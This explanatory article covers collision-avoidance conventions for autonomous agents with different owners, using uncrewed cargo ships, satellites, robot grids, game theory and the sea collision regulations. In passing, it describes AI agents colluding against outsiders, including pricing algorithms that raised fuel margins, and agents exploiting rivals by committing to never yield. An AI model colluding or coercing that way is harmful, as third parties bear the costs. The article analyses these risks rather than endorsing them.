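# Shared rules of the road for autonomous agents with different owners

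## Encounters between agents with different owners

Ships, aircraft, satellites and computer programs increasingly act without a person deciding each move, and they meet others that work for different owners. Rules of the road are the conventions, messages and legal duties that keep these agents out of each other's way when nobody commands them all. The problem is much older than automation. Sailors from different countries have met on open water for centuries, and two ships are still the easiest case to picture.

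Two rival shipping companies each have an uncrewed cargo ship in mid-ocean. One is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour). The other is 6 nautical miles east and 5 north of it, heading west at the same speed. Each has detected the other by radar. If neither changes course or speed, they will pass 0.71 nautical miles (about 1,300 metres) apart in 27 and a half minutes. If both companies require at least one nautical mile between ships, at least one ship has to slow down or turn, and neither company can give orders to the other's ship.

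Each ship in this example is an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. The company behind it is its *principal*, the person, company or state an agent acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use both words in much the same way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, though they admit that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. An *encounter* is a situation in which two or more agents will collide or obstruct each other unless at least one changes its plan. Two programs editing the same file for different people can also be in an encounter.

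How far agents' interests align matters more than who formally owns them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of rules in a simulated society of AI agents, treats agents that work against each other as having several owners, even where one party nominally owns them all. Conversely, rival companies may disagree on every commercial matter and still have nearly the same interest in not losing a ship.

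### How near and how soon

Navigators, and the software that replaces them, judge an encounter by two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is how near two moving objects will pass if neither changes course or speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to reach that point.

Write r for the position of the other ship relative to one's own, and v for the other ship's velocity minus one's own. After a time t the other ship is at r + vt. The square of its distance is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|², which is a parabola in t, and the lowest point of that parabola gives

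TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

If the northbound ship is one's own and vectors list east first and north second, then r = (6, 5). The other ship's velocity is (−12, 0) and one's own is (0, 12), so v = (−12, −12). Then r·v = −72 − 60 = −132 and |v|² = 288, so TCPA is 132/288 = 0.458 hours, or 27.5 minutes. By then the other ship has moved 5.5 miles west and 5.5 miles south relative to one's own, to (0.5, −0.5), which is √0.5 = 0.71 nautical miles away.

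If the two ships have the same velocity, v is zero and the division fails. In that case, *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026) sets the TCPA to zero and the CPA to the present distance, which stays constant. A negative TCPA means the ships are already moving apart.

Software needs both numbers, because a very close pass that is still hours away does not yet call for action, and neither does a wide pass ten minutes from now. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) uses the distance to represent the severity of a possible collision and the time to represent its urgency. (The COLREGs are the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea.) The method in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine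 Navigation* (2026) includes another ship in its avoidance calculation only when both numbers fall below set thresholds. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) refines the timing by placing the critical moment before the closest point, when the distance between the ships first drops below the permitted minimum. For the two cargo ships and their one-mile limit, that is at 25 minutes.

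The CPA doesn't include the side on which the other ship will pass, which matters when a ship changes speed. On present courses, the northbound ship crosses ahead of the other with a mile to spare. If its software slows it to 10 knots as a precaution while the other ship keeps to 12, both ships reach the point where their tracks cross in exactly 30 minutes, and the CPA is zero.

A more basic limit is that both numbers hold only if nobody changes anything, yet an agent calculates them to decide whether to change something. Once one ship acts, the other ship's figures are out of date.

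### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Suppose next that the software reacts more strongly and halves the ship's speed. The table shows the result for each combination, assuming the speed changes immediately (a real ship would take a while to slow down).

| Northbound ship | Westbound ship | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | 12 knots | 0.71 | 27.5 |
| 6 knots | 12 knots | 1.79 | 34 |
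| 12 knots | 6 knots | 3.13 | 32 |
| 6 knots | 6 knots | 0.71 | 55 |

Either ship could have solved the problem alone, but when both slow down, they again come within 0.71 miles of each other, only later. This is *miscoordination*, a bad outcome that all the agents wanted to avoid, caused by their incompatible choices. If each program's designers had tested it against a ship that holds its course, they would have found no error.

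Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination for agents with the same objective, and extend the term to agents whose interests nearly coincide. Their example is two autonomous vehicles acting for different principals on one road, where the harm from a crash would far outweigh the gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre. To produce miscoordination deliberately, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Although each model had learned a good rule, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with two failures for models without the special training. The experimenters built in the conflict, so the failure rate does not indicate how often this would happen on real roads.

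*Conflict*, by contrast, arises when each principal wants the other to bear the burden of avoiding the crash. A cargo ship loses time by slowing down and burns extra fuel on a detour. The burden is greater for satellites, because most cannot refuel and every manoeuvre shortens their working life. Dickey (2023), a space policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, observes that this makes operators reluctant to move when they think the risk is low. She adds that a rule favouring the less manoeuvrable satellite gives operators a reason to understate what theirs can do. A rule can therefore make clear who should move without ending the dispute over who bears the burden. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, a simulation study based on a recent catalogue of objects in orbit, found that the choice of right-of-way rule changed both how efficiently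 satellites avoided collisions and how the work was divided among operators. Requiring the lighter satellite to move spread the work more evenly.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly, for any outcome between agents with partly differing goals that could have been better for one without being worse for another. An example would be two ships that scrape hulls because each held its course, waiting for the other to give way. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but warn that greater capability may make conflict worse. That seems right for ships. Better radar and software would help with the last row of the table, but they would not change who pays for the fuel, so the owners' interests would still differ.

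In *collusion*, agents coordinate well at the expense of somebody outside. The two companies' cargo ships might learn to make room for each other and hold their course against everyone else, so that they were never late or damaged but fishing boats always had to scatter. Pricing software provides a real example. From 2017 many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that adjust their prices, and investigations that Hammond and colleagues describe found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Software can produce such a result without any developer intending it. This is a problem for anyone designing ways for agents to coordinate, because two ships that can use a channel to agree to avoid each other can also use it to agree to act against a third.

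### A controller, a rule or an agreement

There are three ways to keep the two cargo ships apart. A central controller with authority over both could order one to slow down. A rule both ships know beforehand could require one to give way, as the COLREGs do. Or the ships could agree on the spot, say by one announcing that it will slow to 6 knots and the other replying that it will carry on.

Controllers, rules and agreements have different requirements. A controller must have power over every agent present, a good picture of the traffic and a working link to each agent. A rule needs no link, so it is especially useful when there is no time to talk or nobody answers, but both agents must have the same rule and classify the situation in the same way. An agreement can fit circumstances that no rule-maker foresaw, but it requires time, a communication channel and a shared understanding of what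 the words commit each side to. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce its intended action and the rest will adapt, since none gains by lying. When the burden of adapting falls unequally, an announcement is no longer enough, because an agent can gain by falsely claiming that it is unable to turn.

Having one organisation in charge does not guarantee safety either. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials worked on the software fault, another drone boat ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and fell back into the water, Reuters reported that August. The boats came from competing manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, but were in the same test. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between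 the boats' onboard systems and the external software for steering them. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) called it apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. The collision shows how much a central arrangement depends on communication between its parts, though it was not miscoordination in the sense above, since a drifting boat makes no choices.

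### Where nobody is in charge

Air traffic control, the familiar example of a central controller, exists because states have divided responsibility for it among themselves. Dickey contrasts this with the sea, where vast areas have no responsible state, and with orbit, where no area has one. There, operators decide for themselves how to avoid a collision.

At sea, the lack of a common authority is deliberate. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the high seas are open to all states, and no state may validly claim sovereignty over any part of them. Article 92 places a ship there under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, apart from exceptional cases set out in treaties. If the two cargo ships fly different flags, no government has authority over both.

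Closer to land, shore stations called vessel traffic services track ships by radar and contact them by radio. Governments may make their use compulsory only within territorial seas. According to *Vessel Traffic Services*, a history and summary by the International Maritime Organization (IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping), some feared that the stations would encroach on the master's responsibility for the ship. IMO's 1985 guidelines therefore left decisions on manoeuvring with the master, even where use of the service was compulsory.

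The law for orbit follows a similar pattern. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*), no state may appropriate any part of outer space. Each state must authorise and supervise its own private operators, and the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Both this treaty and the law of the sea oblige states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others, but that duty does not settle which of two satellites should move. As a result, Johnson (2015) noted in *Right of Way for On-Orbit Space Traffic Management*, no single authority could issue binding instructions to two satellites on a collision course.

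Satellite operators do have something close to a central source of information. The US Space Force and other bodies track tens of thousands of objects in orbit and notify the operators when they predict a close pass, or conjunction. The operators must then agree between themselves on any maneuver to avoid a collision, often by email (D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang, 2025, in *Space Safety and Sustainability*).

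The internet has no central controller, though no treaty forbids one. The network grew without one, "rather than from a Grand Plan", as Carpenter (1996) puts it in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*. Software agents also lack a common controller. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, describes two agents that serve different people and can both edit one shared code repository. Existing protocols let an agent use a tool, or let a coordinating program delegate work to others, but here no single principal has the authority to direct both agents. They may overwrite each other's changes or, worse, produce a merged result that looks fine but is inconsistent underneath.

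Software agents may also lack the facts that a ship's radar supplies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, warns that an agent in an open environment may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or even whether the other party is an AI. The other party's behaviour is weak evidence, because it takes many interactions to build up and a hostile party can fake it. The framework leaves organisations the option of keeping their agents out of such environments, whereas a shipping company has to use shared waters to carry cargo to another continent.

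## How a convention settles who gives way

Suppose the two cargo ships cannot talk to each other, and each must decide once whether to hold its course and speed or turn. If both hold, they collide and each owner loses 100. If only one turns, its owner loses 1 for the detour and the other owner loses nothing. If both turn, they get in each other's way again and each owner loses 3 before the ships are clear. Only the relative size of these numbers matters. Each cell of the table gives the northbound ship's result first.

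| | Westbound ship holds | Westbound ship turns |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound ship holds | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| Northbound ship turns | −1, 0 | −3, −3 |

Game theorists call a combination of choices an *equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Two are obvious here: the northbound ship turns while the westbound ship holds, or the reverse. But the table is symmetrical, so neither ship has a reason to aim for one equilibrium over the other. If they aim for different ones, they both hold or both turn.

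### Two ships without a rule

There is a third equilibrium, in which each ship is unpredictable to the other. Let p be the probability that the other ship holds. The expected results are then

Hold: −100p

Turn: −1 × p − 3 × (1 − p) = 2p − 3

Holding and turning are equally good when 102p = 3, so p = 1/34. Holding is better if the other ship is less likely than that to hold, and turning is better if it is more likely. When both ships hold with probability 1/34, neither can gain by changing. They collide in one encounter out of 34² = 1,156, and each loses 100/34, or about 2.94, per encounter on average.

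Both ships turn in 94% of encounters, and these double turns account for about 2.83 of the 2.94 lost. Collisions account for very little of it.

This applies even if no ship is programmed to choose at random. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, the game theorist Aumann (1987) treats every player as making a definite choice, and the probabilities as the other players' uncertainty about that choice. The 1/34 is still a benchmark rather than a forecast, since real ships without a rule might do better or worse.

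### A signal that both ships can see

The table leaves out which side each ship sees the other on, which both ships can observe. When two ships cross, one has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side, and the other has the first on its port (left-hand) side. In the example, the northbound ship has the westbound ship to starboard. Suppose the rule is that the ship with the other to starboard turns and the other holds. The ship that must keep clear is the *give-way* ship, and the one that must hold its course and speed is the *stand-on* ship.

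Each ship does best to obey if it expects the other to obey. The northbound ship loses 1 by turning and would lose 100 by holding. The westbound ship loses nothing by holding and would lose 3 by turning. A ship that is in each role half the time loses 0.5 per encounter on average, instead of 2.94. Even a ship that had to give way every time would lose only 1 per encounter.

Aumann's name for such an arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium*. Chance draws a combination of actions and suggests to each player its own part, and no player can gain by departing from the suggestion while the others follow theirs. Write P(j,k) for the probability that the signal suggests action j to one player and k to the other, and h(j,k) for the first player's payoff. For every suggested action j and every alternative i, the condition is

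Σₖ P(j,k) × [h(j,k) − h(i,k)] ≥ 0

with a matching condition for the other player. In the crossing, each assignment of roles has probability 1/2. The sum for the give-way role is ½ × (−1 + 100) = 49.5, and for the stand-on role it is ½ × (0 + 3) = 1.5. Both are positive, so the rule passes, though the stand-on ship's margin is much the thinner of the two.

A visible signal does not help in every game. In Aumann's example, Chicken, two players who both yield get 6 each, a player who yields alone gets 2 while the other gets 7, and two who both refuse get nothing. Without a signal, the symmetric mixed equilibrium gives each player 4⅔ on average, while taking turns at yielding gives only 4.5. The average rises to 5 if a device picks at random among the three outcomes in which somebody yields and shows each player only its own move. Right of way works so well for the ships because a ship that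 turns does worse if the other turns too.

### Focal points and precedent

The mathematics would be the same if the ship that has the other on its port side had to turn, or if both ships watched the same coin toss, but it does not explain how two strangers come to use the same signal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) looked at how people manage this without communicating and argued that most situations offer some *focal point*, an option conspicuous enough that each person expects the other to expect it.

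In one of Schelling's informal tests, players in roles A and B each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A won $3 and B won $2; if both chose tails, the prizes were reversed; if they differed, neither won anything. Sixteen of the 22 A players chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B players, who stood to win more from tails. In another game, three players each wrote down the letters A, B and C and won only if their orders matched, with the largest prize going to the player whose letter came first. Of the 16 players with the letter C, 14 put their own letter last. The disadvantaged player goes along because no other choice is likely to match, and a give-way ship turns for much the same reason.

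But conspicuousness alone would be a poor basis for navigation. Schelling's heads-or-tails players, if paired at random, would match only 58% of the time. Experience makes expectations firmer, which is the subject of Lewis's 1969 philosophical study, *Convention*. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or neither did, they stayed cut off. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back while the other waited. As with right of way, each person followed the same rule but acted differently depending on their role.

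Lewis's first definition of a convention has three conditions, none of which requires people to have made an agreement. In a recurring situation, everyone in a population conforms to some regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. The reason for that preference must be that the situation is a coordination problem, where interests mostly coincide and there are at least two workable solutions.

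Lewis also requires that no one would have been better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. The crossing meets this requirement because the give-way ship, which loses 1, would lose 3 if the stand-on ship turned as well. Chicken doesn't meet it, because a player who yields would always have done better if the other had yielded too. This gives the yielding player more reason for resentment, and makes a rule for Chicken less like a convention in Lewis's sense.

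According to Lewis, how sure an agent must be that the other will conform depends on the payoffs. In the crossing, the two roles require very different levels of confidence. The give-way ship should turn if it sees more than a 3% chance that the other will hold, while the stand-on ship should hold only if it is more than 97% sure (33/34) that the other will turn.

### When some agents follow the opposite rule

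Aumann proved that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium if the players start from the same probabilities and it is common knowledge that each does the best it can with its information. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Ships whose makers have installed different rules may not start from the same probabilities, so they can see the same positions and courses and reach opposite conclusions about which ship will turn.

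Suppose a share q of agents follows the opposite rule, turning when the other ship is to port, and nobody corrects the mistake late. Two agents with the same rule pass safely, whichever rule it is. When the rules differ, the result depends on which side each ship is on. Both ships hold course in q(1 − q) of all encounters, and both turn in another q(1 − q). At q = 1%, 0.99% of encounters end in collision, more than eleven times the 0.087% rate with no rule.

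The 1% fleet has more collisions than a fleet with no rule, but its average loss is still smaller, at 1.51 per encounter against 2.94, because 98% of encounters now go smoothly. With these payoffs, the collision rate exceeds the no-rule level once about one agent in 1,150 has the wrong rule, while the average loss exceeds its no-rule level only once about 2.5% of agents do. A regulator who cares mainly about sinkings would want the stricter threshold.

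The losses fall mostly on the minority. At q = 1%, an agent with the opposite rule loses about 51 per encounter on average, and one with the usual rule loses about 1. An agent that can choose between the two rules does best to adopt whichever one more than half of the others follow. This is a simple explanation of how conventions spread, and it fits Lewis's description, in which people's experience of conformity leads them to expect more of it, and that expectation gives them a reason to conform. A small early lead can determine which rule becomes the convention, and groups of language models can arrive at conventions in a similar way. An established convention is hard to replace, even with a better one, because whoever switches first is in the minority. Changing sides of the road, as Sweden did in 1967, only works if everyone does it together.

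A convention can also break down through doubt before a rival rule has a majority. In a population split between the two rules, a ship that always turns loses 2 per encounter on average, whatever the split. Always turning is better than following the usual rule once more than one agent in 34 follows the opposite rule.

### Social laws for machines

Designers of robots usually want a rule in place before anything moves, rather than waiting for a habit to form as people in Oberlin could. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) were thinking of a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots in one Stanford building, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, and if the robots had to negotiate every time they met, they might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a *social law*, a set of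 restrictions that each programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two will meet head-on.

To see how much such a law costs, Shoham and Tennenholtz worked through robots on a grid of n rows and n columns. Under their simplest law, all robots follow a single winding loop through every point. They never collide, even if they are blind, but a robot may have to go round the whole grid, some n² steps, to reach a point next door. Familiar rules such as giving way to a robot from the right leave more freedom, but quickly lead to deadlock. (If four robots reach a junction together, each has another on its right, and all four wait.)

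A more elaborate law avoids both problems. It lays out one-way lanes, lets robots through junctions in order of arrival, gives column traffic priority in a tie, and prescribes how to move in the areas between lanes. Under this law, robots that can see one step away never collide. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid can be done in roughly t + 2n steps, so crossing the grid takes about three times as long as it would for a robot alone.

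Shoham and Tennenholtz studied whether a computer could find such laws by itself. They call a law *useful* if an agent that obeys it can get from any important state to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. They proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that there is none, is NP-complete. This means that a proposed law is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition becomes a step that an agent must take, and the step works only if the law forbids a contrary action. A law that lets the agent complete every step gives a solution to the puzzle, so a fast general method for finding laws would also solve these puzzles quickly.

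The computing time needed to find a law grows only polynomially with the number of states if only a few actions can change any given state, the number of important states is fixed, and a short plan with a predictable route connects each pair of important states. Dropping any one of the last three restrictions (the fixed number, the shortness or the predictability) makes the problem NP-complete again. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because designers need to find a law only once, before the robots start, and people can think of some laws, such as keeping right, without a search algorithm.

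For agents with different owners, a bigger gap is the assumption that everyone obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how vulnerable their robot society would be to rogues. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) took up part of this question, noting that it may be irrational to obey some laws when each agent has a different designer. He called a law *stable* if an agent gains nothing by breaking it while the other obeys. He assumed cautious agents that choose whatever gives the best result in the worst case. Without a law, two such agents in the crossing would both turn every time, since turning risks a loss of at most 3 and not turning risks a loss of 100. The starboard rule is stable because it guarantees one agent −1 and the other 0, and either would lose that guarantee by breaking it. However, Tennenholtz showed that some encounters have no stable law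 and that finding one is intractable in general.

Much of this work is decades old. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that people now building agents on language models may waste effort on problems earlier research has already dealt with.

### What makes a good rule

In *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*, Cannell (1981) complained that arguments about the collision regulations mixed personal experience with very general mathematics, with no accepted criteria for judging either. He wanted a formal statement of what a successful rule of the road must achieve. The crossing game and the robot grid provide at least part of that statement.

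A rule should be complete, giving the agents compatible actions in every encounter that can arise. The starboard rule alone is incomplete because two ships meeting exactly head-on are not on either side of each other. A rule that works for any pair can also fail for a group, as with the four robots at the junction. If two agents are in identical positions, a *tie-break rule* has to create a difference between them. Collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft, for instance, can compare identity numbers.

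The rule must also depend on something that both sides can observe. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of a law against leaving garbage in public places, which requires that one can recognise both. A ship can measure another's position and heading, and from these work out its own position as seen from the other ship. It cannot measure the other's cargo or fuel, and an owner might misreport them. Dickey worried about such misreporting under rules that favour less manoeuvrable satellites. Lewis mentions that the older person could have rung back in Oberlin, but callers would then have needed to know each other's ages, whereas both always knew who had made the call.

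Two parties can see the same facts and still draw different rules from them. Suppose I rang you yesterday and rang back when we were cut off. If you ring me today and we are cut off again, the precedent could mean that I ring back or that the original caller does. Lewis thinks further precedents usually settle such doubts, but software that has learned from a narrow set of encounters may not have them. More information can even make agreement harder. When Schelling asked pairs to share a $25 tax bill without communicating, and told them that their incomes were $100 and $150, most split it in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. A rule that weighs many factors may be fairer, but it gives two programs more chances to disagree.

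Clarity about who will go first also has to come early enough to be useful. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 simulated crossings in which one person controlled a pedestrian's speed and another a vehicle's. Who would go first soon became predictable in the smoothest crossings, but stayed uncertain until late in those that ended in a collision.

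If two ships mix up their roles under the starboard rule, they are as likely to both hold course as to both turn, and both holding is 33 times as bad. The natural safeguard is for the stand-on ship to turn late if the other does nothing. In the fleet where 1% of agents have the wrong rule, these late turns would have to prevent about 91% of the collisions just to bring the collision rate back to what it would be with no rule.

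Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, argue that a law should constrain agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their abilities or aims change. But agents with more freedom can be harder to predict. A stand-on ship gives up nearly all its freedom for a few minutes, which lets the other ship plan.

### Do agents that always yield get exploited?

A cautious company might well prefer a ship that always turns to any rule, because such a ship can never collide in this game, but that design gives rivals a reason to hold. Against a ship that is certain to turn, a rival loses nothing by holding and 3 by turning, regardless of who has the right of way. The cautious ship then loses 1 in every encounter and the rival loses nothing, whereas under the rule each would lose 0.5 on average. If every company chose the cautious design, all would lose 3 per encounter,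 and the first to switch to holding would lose nothing. Companies would continue to gain by switching until about one ship in 34 always held, and the collision rate would return to one in 1,156.

An agent can also make others give way by announcing what it will do and shutting out replies. In Schelling's example, one of two people trying to meet announces by radio that he will wait where he is and that his receiver is broken, so the other has to walk to him. A ship that broadcast its refusal to turn and ignored all replies would put other ships in the same position. *An extension of Aumann's approach for reducing game theory*, which analyses idealised decision-makers, describes something similar in the game of Chicken. Agents that choose a whole policy in advance can exploit agents that weigh each act separately, if policies are visible in the right way. But when two agents that choose policies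 in advance meet, the analysis leaves many outcomes possible, so refusing to yield is not a strategy everyone can safely adopt.

A right-of-way rule does not require anyone to yield every time. If the stand-on ship holds its course, a give-way ship that also holds loses 100 in an attempt to save 1. But no responsible designer would have the stand-on ship hold until impact. The late turn that protects it against another ship's mistake also protects a ship that breaks the rule on purpose, so if the stand-on ship can always escape in time, the rule-breaker loses nothing.

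A penalty then has to supply the missing incentive. Lewis considered fines for driving on the wrong side of the road unnecessary, because drivers already want to be on the same side as everyone else. His argument holds only if breaking the rule is likely to cause a collision. When the other ship will get out of the way, the expected penalty has to exceed the 1 that the rule-breaker saves, so the fine must be more than 10 if the authorities catch one violation in ten.

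There is little direct evidence on exploitation, but Yang and colleagues measured a disadvantage of caution. They put five language models, mostly lightweight versions, in the place of one player at 6,924 moments from the recorded crossings. Prompting the models to put avoiding a collision ahead of passing first reduced the estimated collision risk, but they then went first less often than people did. The other player's movements were recorded, so that player could not learn to take advantage of the models.

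The models did better with prompts based on how people had coordinated, including a tendency to yield to whichever side had the advantage in position and speed. Three of the five then had a lower estimated collision risk than the human players and still went first about as often. In live play, where people could react, a model built on the same principles scored 43% higher than pairs of humans. This suggests that an agent doesn't have to choose between being aggressive and always giving way, at least over a short experiment. But the human norm favored the vehicle, which was more likely to go first even from equal starting positions, although the pedestrian lost 150 points in a collision and the vehicle only 100.

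## The collision regulations at sea and what they leave open

In 1840 Trinity House, the London corporation responsible for lighthouses, drew up a rule that required both steamships on crossing courses to turn to starboard. The COLREGs instead give the two ships different roles, and their Rule 15 is the starboard rule of the crossing game. An international conference agreed the present text in 1972. It now has 41 rules, partly because it has to cover more than which ship turns. A ship must first find out that it is in an encounter, and it must know what to do if the other ship does nothing.

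### Is there a risk of collision?

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, by hearing and by any other suitable means. Rule 7 requires it to work out whether there is a risk of collision, and to assume there is if in doubt. The basic test is the other ship's compass bearing, the direction in which it appears. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the ships are on course to collide.

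Suppose the two cargo ships meet on a clear night, and their masthead lights are visible at six nautical miles, the minimum range for large ships. They come into sight of each other about six and a half minutes after the start of the example, when the westbound ship bears 52 degrees from north. Three minutes later it bears 53 degrees. The software can calculate from radar that the ships will pass 0.71 miles apart, but a person with a hand compass would hardly notice a one-degree change. Under Rule 7, ships must assume a risk if the bearing "does not appreciably change", but the rule doesn't give a number of degrees. It also requires them to assume a risk when in doubt, so both ships should do so here.

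The closest point of approach (CPA) would be a more exact test. But *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (Briggs and Hamblen, 2021), a UK Supreme Court judgment, points out that the rules must also work for a dinghy with an outboard motor and no radar. Even on large ships, the electronic aids may be broken or off, whereas almost every vessel has a compass.

### Which ship gives way?

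The next group of rules applies only when the ships are in sight of each other, which means by eye and not by radar. It divides encounters between two power-driven ships into three types.

- *Overtaking* (Rule 13). A ship that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the direction at right angles to its side) must keep clear. This overrides the crossing rule. Ships' lights change at the same angle, from a coloured sidelight to a sternlight, so the approaching ship can tell at night which rule applies.
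- *Head-on* (Rule 14). Ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses must both turn to starboard.
- *Crossing* (Rule 15). In every other case, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead.

The westbound cargo ship is about 50 degrees to the right of the northbound ship's bow, and the northbound ship is about 40 degrees to the left of the westbound ship's bow. That makes it a crossing, and the northbound ship gives way.

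Rule 18 can reverse this result. It requires an ordinary power-driven ship to keep clear of a vessel that is not under command, restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, fishing or sailing. Such vessels show special lights or shapes, so the other ship can see that the exception applies.

An autonomous ship's place in this ranking determines which vessels must keep clear of it. One proposal in the United States would have classed uncrewed autonomous vessels as "restricted in their ability to manoeuvre", which would have required ordinary ships to keep clear of them. Mariners seem to dislike the idea. In *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a Kobe University study, Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022) surveyed 130 captains, navigation officers and pilots, and 106 said they would treat an autonomous ship as an ordinary power-driven vessel.

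### Acting, holding on and acting late

Rule 16 calls for the give-way ship to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". Rule 8 adds that a change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice, and that a series of small changes should be avoided. The worked crossing shows a second reason to avoid small changes. Suppose the northbound ship turns to starboard ten minutes into the example, when the ships are five miles apart, the turn takes effect at once, and the westbound ship holds its course and speed. The results are as follows.

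| Northbound ship's turn to starboard | CPA (nautical miles) | Northbound ship passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | ahead |
| 15 degrees | 0.05 | ahead |
| 30 degrees | 0.60 | astern |
| 40 degrees | 1.03 | astern |
| 60 degrees | 1.86 | astern |

A 15-degree turn reduces the gap to about 100 metres, because the northbound ship loses most of its lead without falling behind the other ship. It has to turn about 40 degrees to pass astern with the mile of clearance both companies require.

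The stand-on ship's duties under Rule 17 change as the ships get closer. At first the westbound ship must keep its course and speed. As soon as it becomes apparent that the northbound ship is not taking proper action, the westbound ship *may* act. Once the ships are so close that the northbound ship can no longer prevent a collision alone, the westbound ship *must* act. If it acts while action is still optional, it should, where possible, not turn to port for a ship on its own port side. A turn to port would take it south, into the path of a northbound ship that had turned east late. The northbound ship must keep clear throughout.

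The crossing game needed this late turn as a safeguard. In the game, though, a ship acted late only if the other had failed to act. At sea, there is a period when the give-way ship still must act and the stand-on ship already may.

### When the ships cannot see each other

Under Rule 19, there is no give-way or stand-on ship when ships are in or near restricted visibility, such as fog, and not in sight of one another. Both are responsible for avoiding a close pass. A ship that detects another by radar alone must take any avoiding action in ample time. It should avoid turning to port for a ship ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship, and avoid turning towards a ship abeam or further back. If it hears a fog signal ahead, or can't avoid a close pass with a ship ahead, it must normally slow to the lowest speed at which it can still steer.

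If both cargo ships turn 30 degrees to starboard after ten minutes, they pass 1.9 miles apart. If both halve their speed instead, they still pass 0.71 miles apart, as in the earlier table. Rule 19 guides ships towards compatible turns but allows incompatible changes of speed.

Software may struggle to choose between Rule 19 and the rules for ships in sight of one another. The COLREGs define restricted visibility by its causes, such as fog, snow and sandstorms, but give no distance. Porathe points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* that an autonomous ship may be in clear air while the other is hidden in a fog bank. Its infrared cameras may also pick up a ship whose crew can't see it. Miyoshi and colleagues favour the interpretation that sight has to be mutual, so Rule 19 would apply to both ships. A program that treated its own camera image as enough to establish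 sight might hold its course as the stand-on ship when it should be manoeuvring.

### How early is early?

Porathe finds that the regulations give no numbers for "early", "substantial", "ample time" or "safe speed", which a programmer would need to quantify. This is partly deliberate, since the right number depends on where the ships are. He cites advice from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, to aim for a closest point of approach (CPA) of two miles in the open sea and one mile in restricted waters. Yet the nautical experts advising an English court regarded three tenths of a mile as enough just outside the Gulf port of Jebel Ali.

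Miyoshi and colleagues asked the respondents who wanted a numerical standard for "ample time" to suggest one. Answers included 6, 8 and 12 miles. Nobody suggested two miles or less, and some said no figure was possible because it would depend on the traffic.

Local customs add to the difficulty. An officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark told Porathe that his ship, which did more than 30 knots, kept clear of everything that moved. This may be courteous, but it means the ferry often changes course when the COLREGs require it to hold its course. Crews who regularly sail the route can learn to expect this, but a visiting crew that knows only the COLREGs will expect the ferry to hold its course.

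### Borderline cases and third ships

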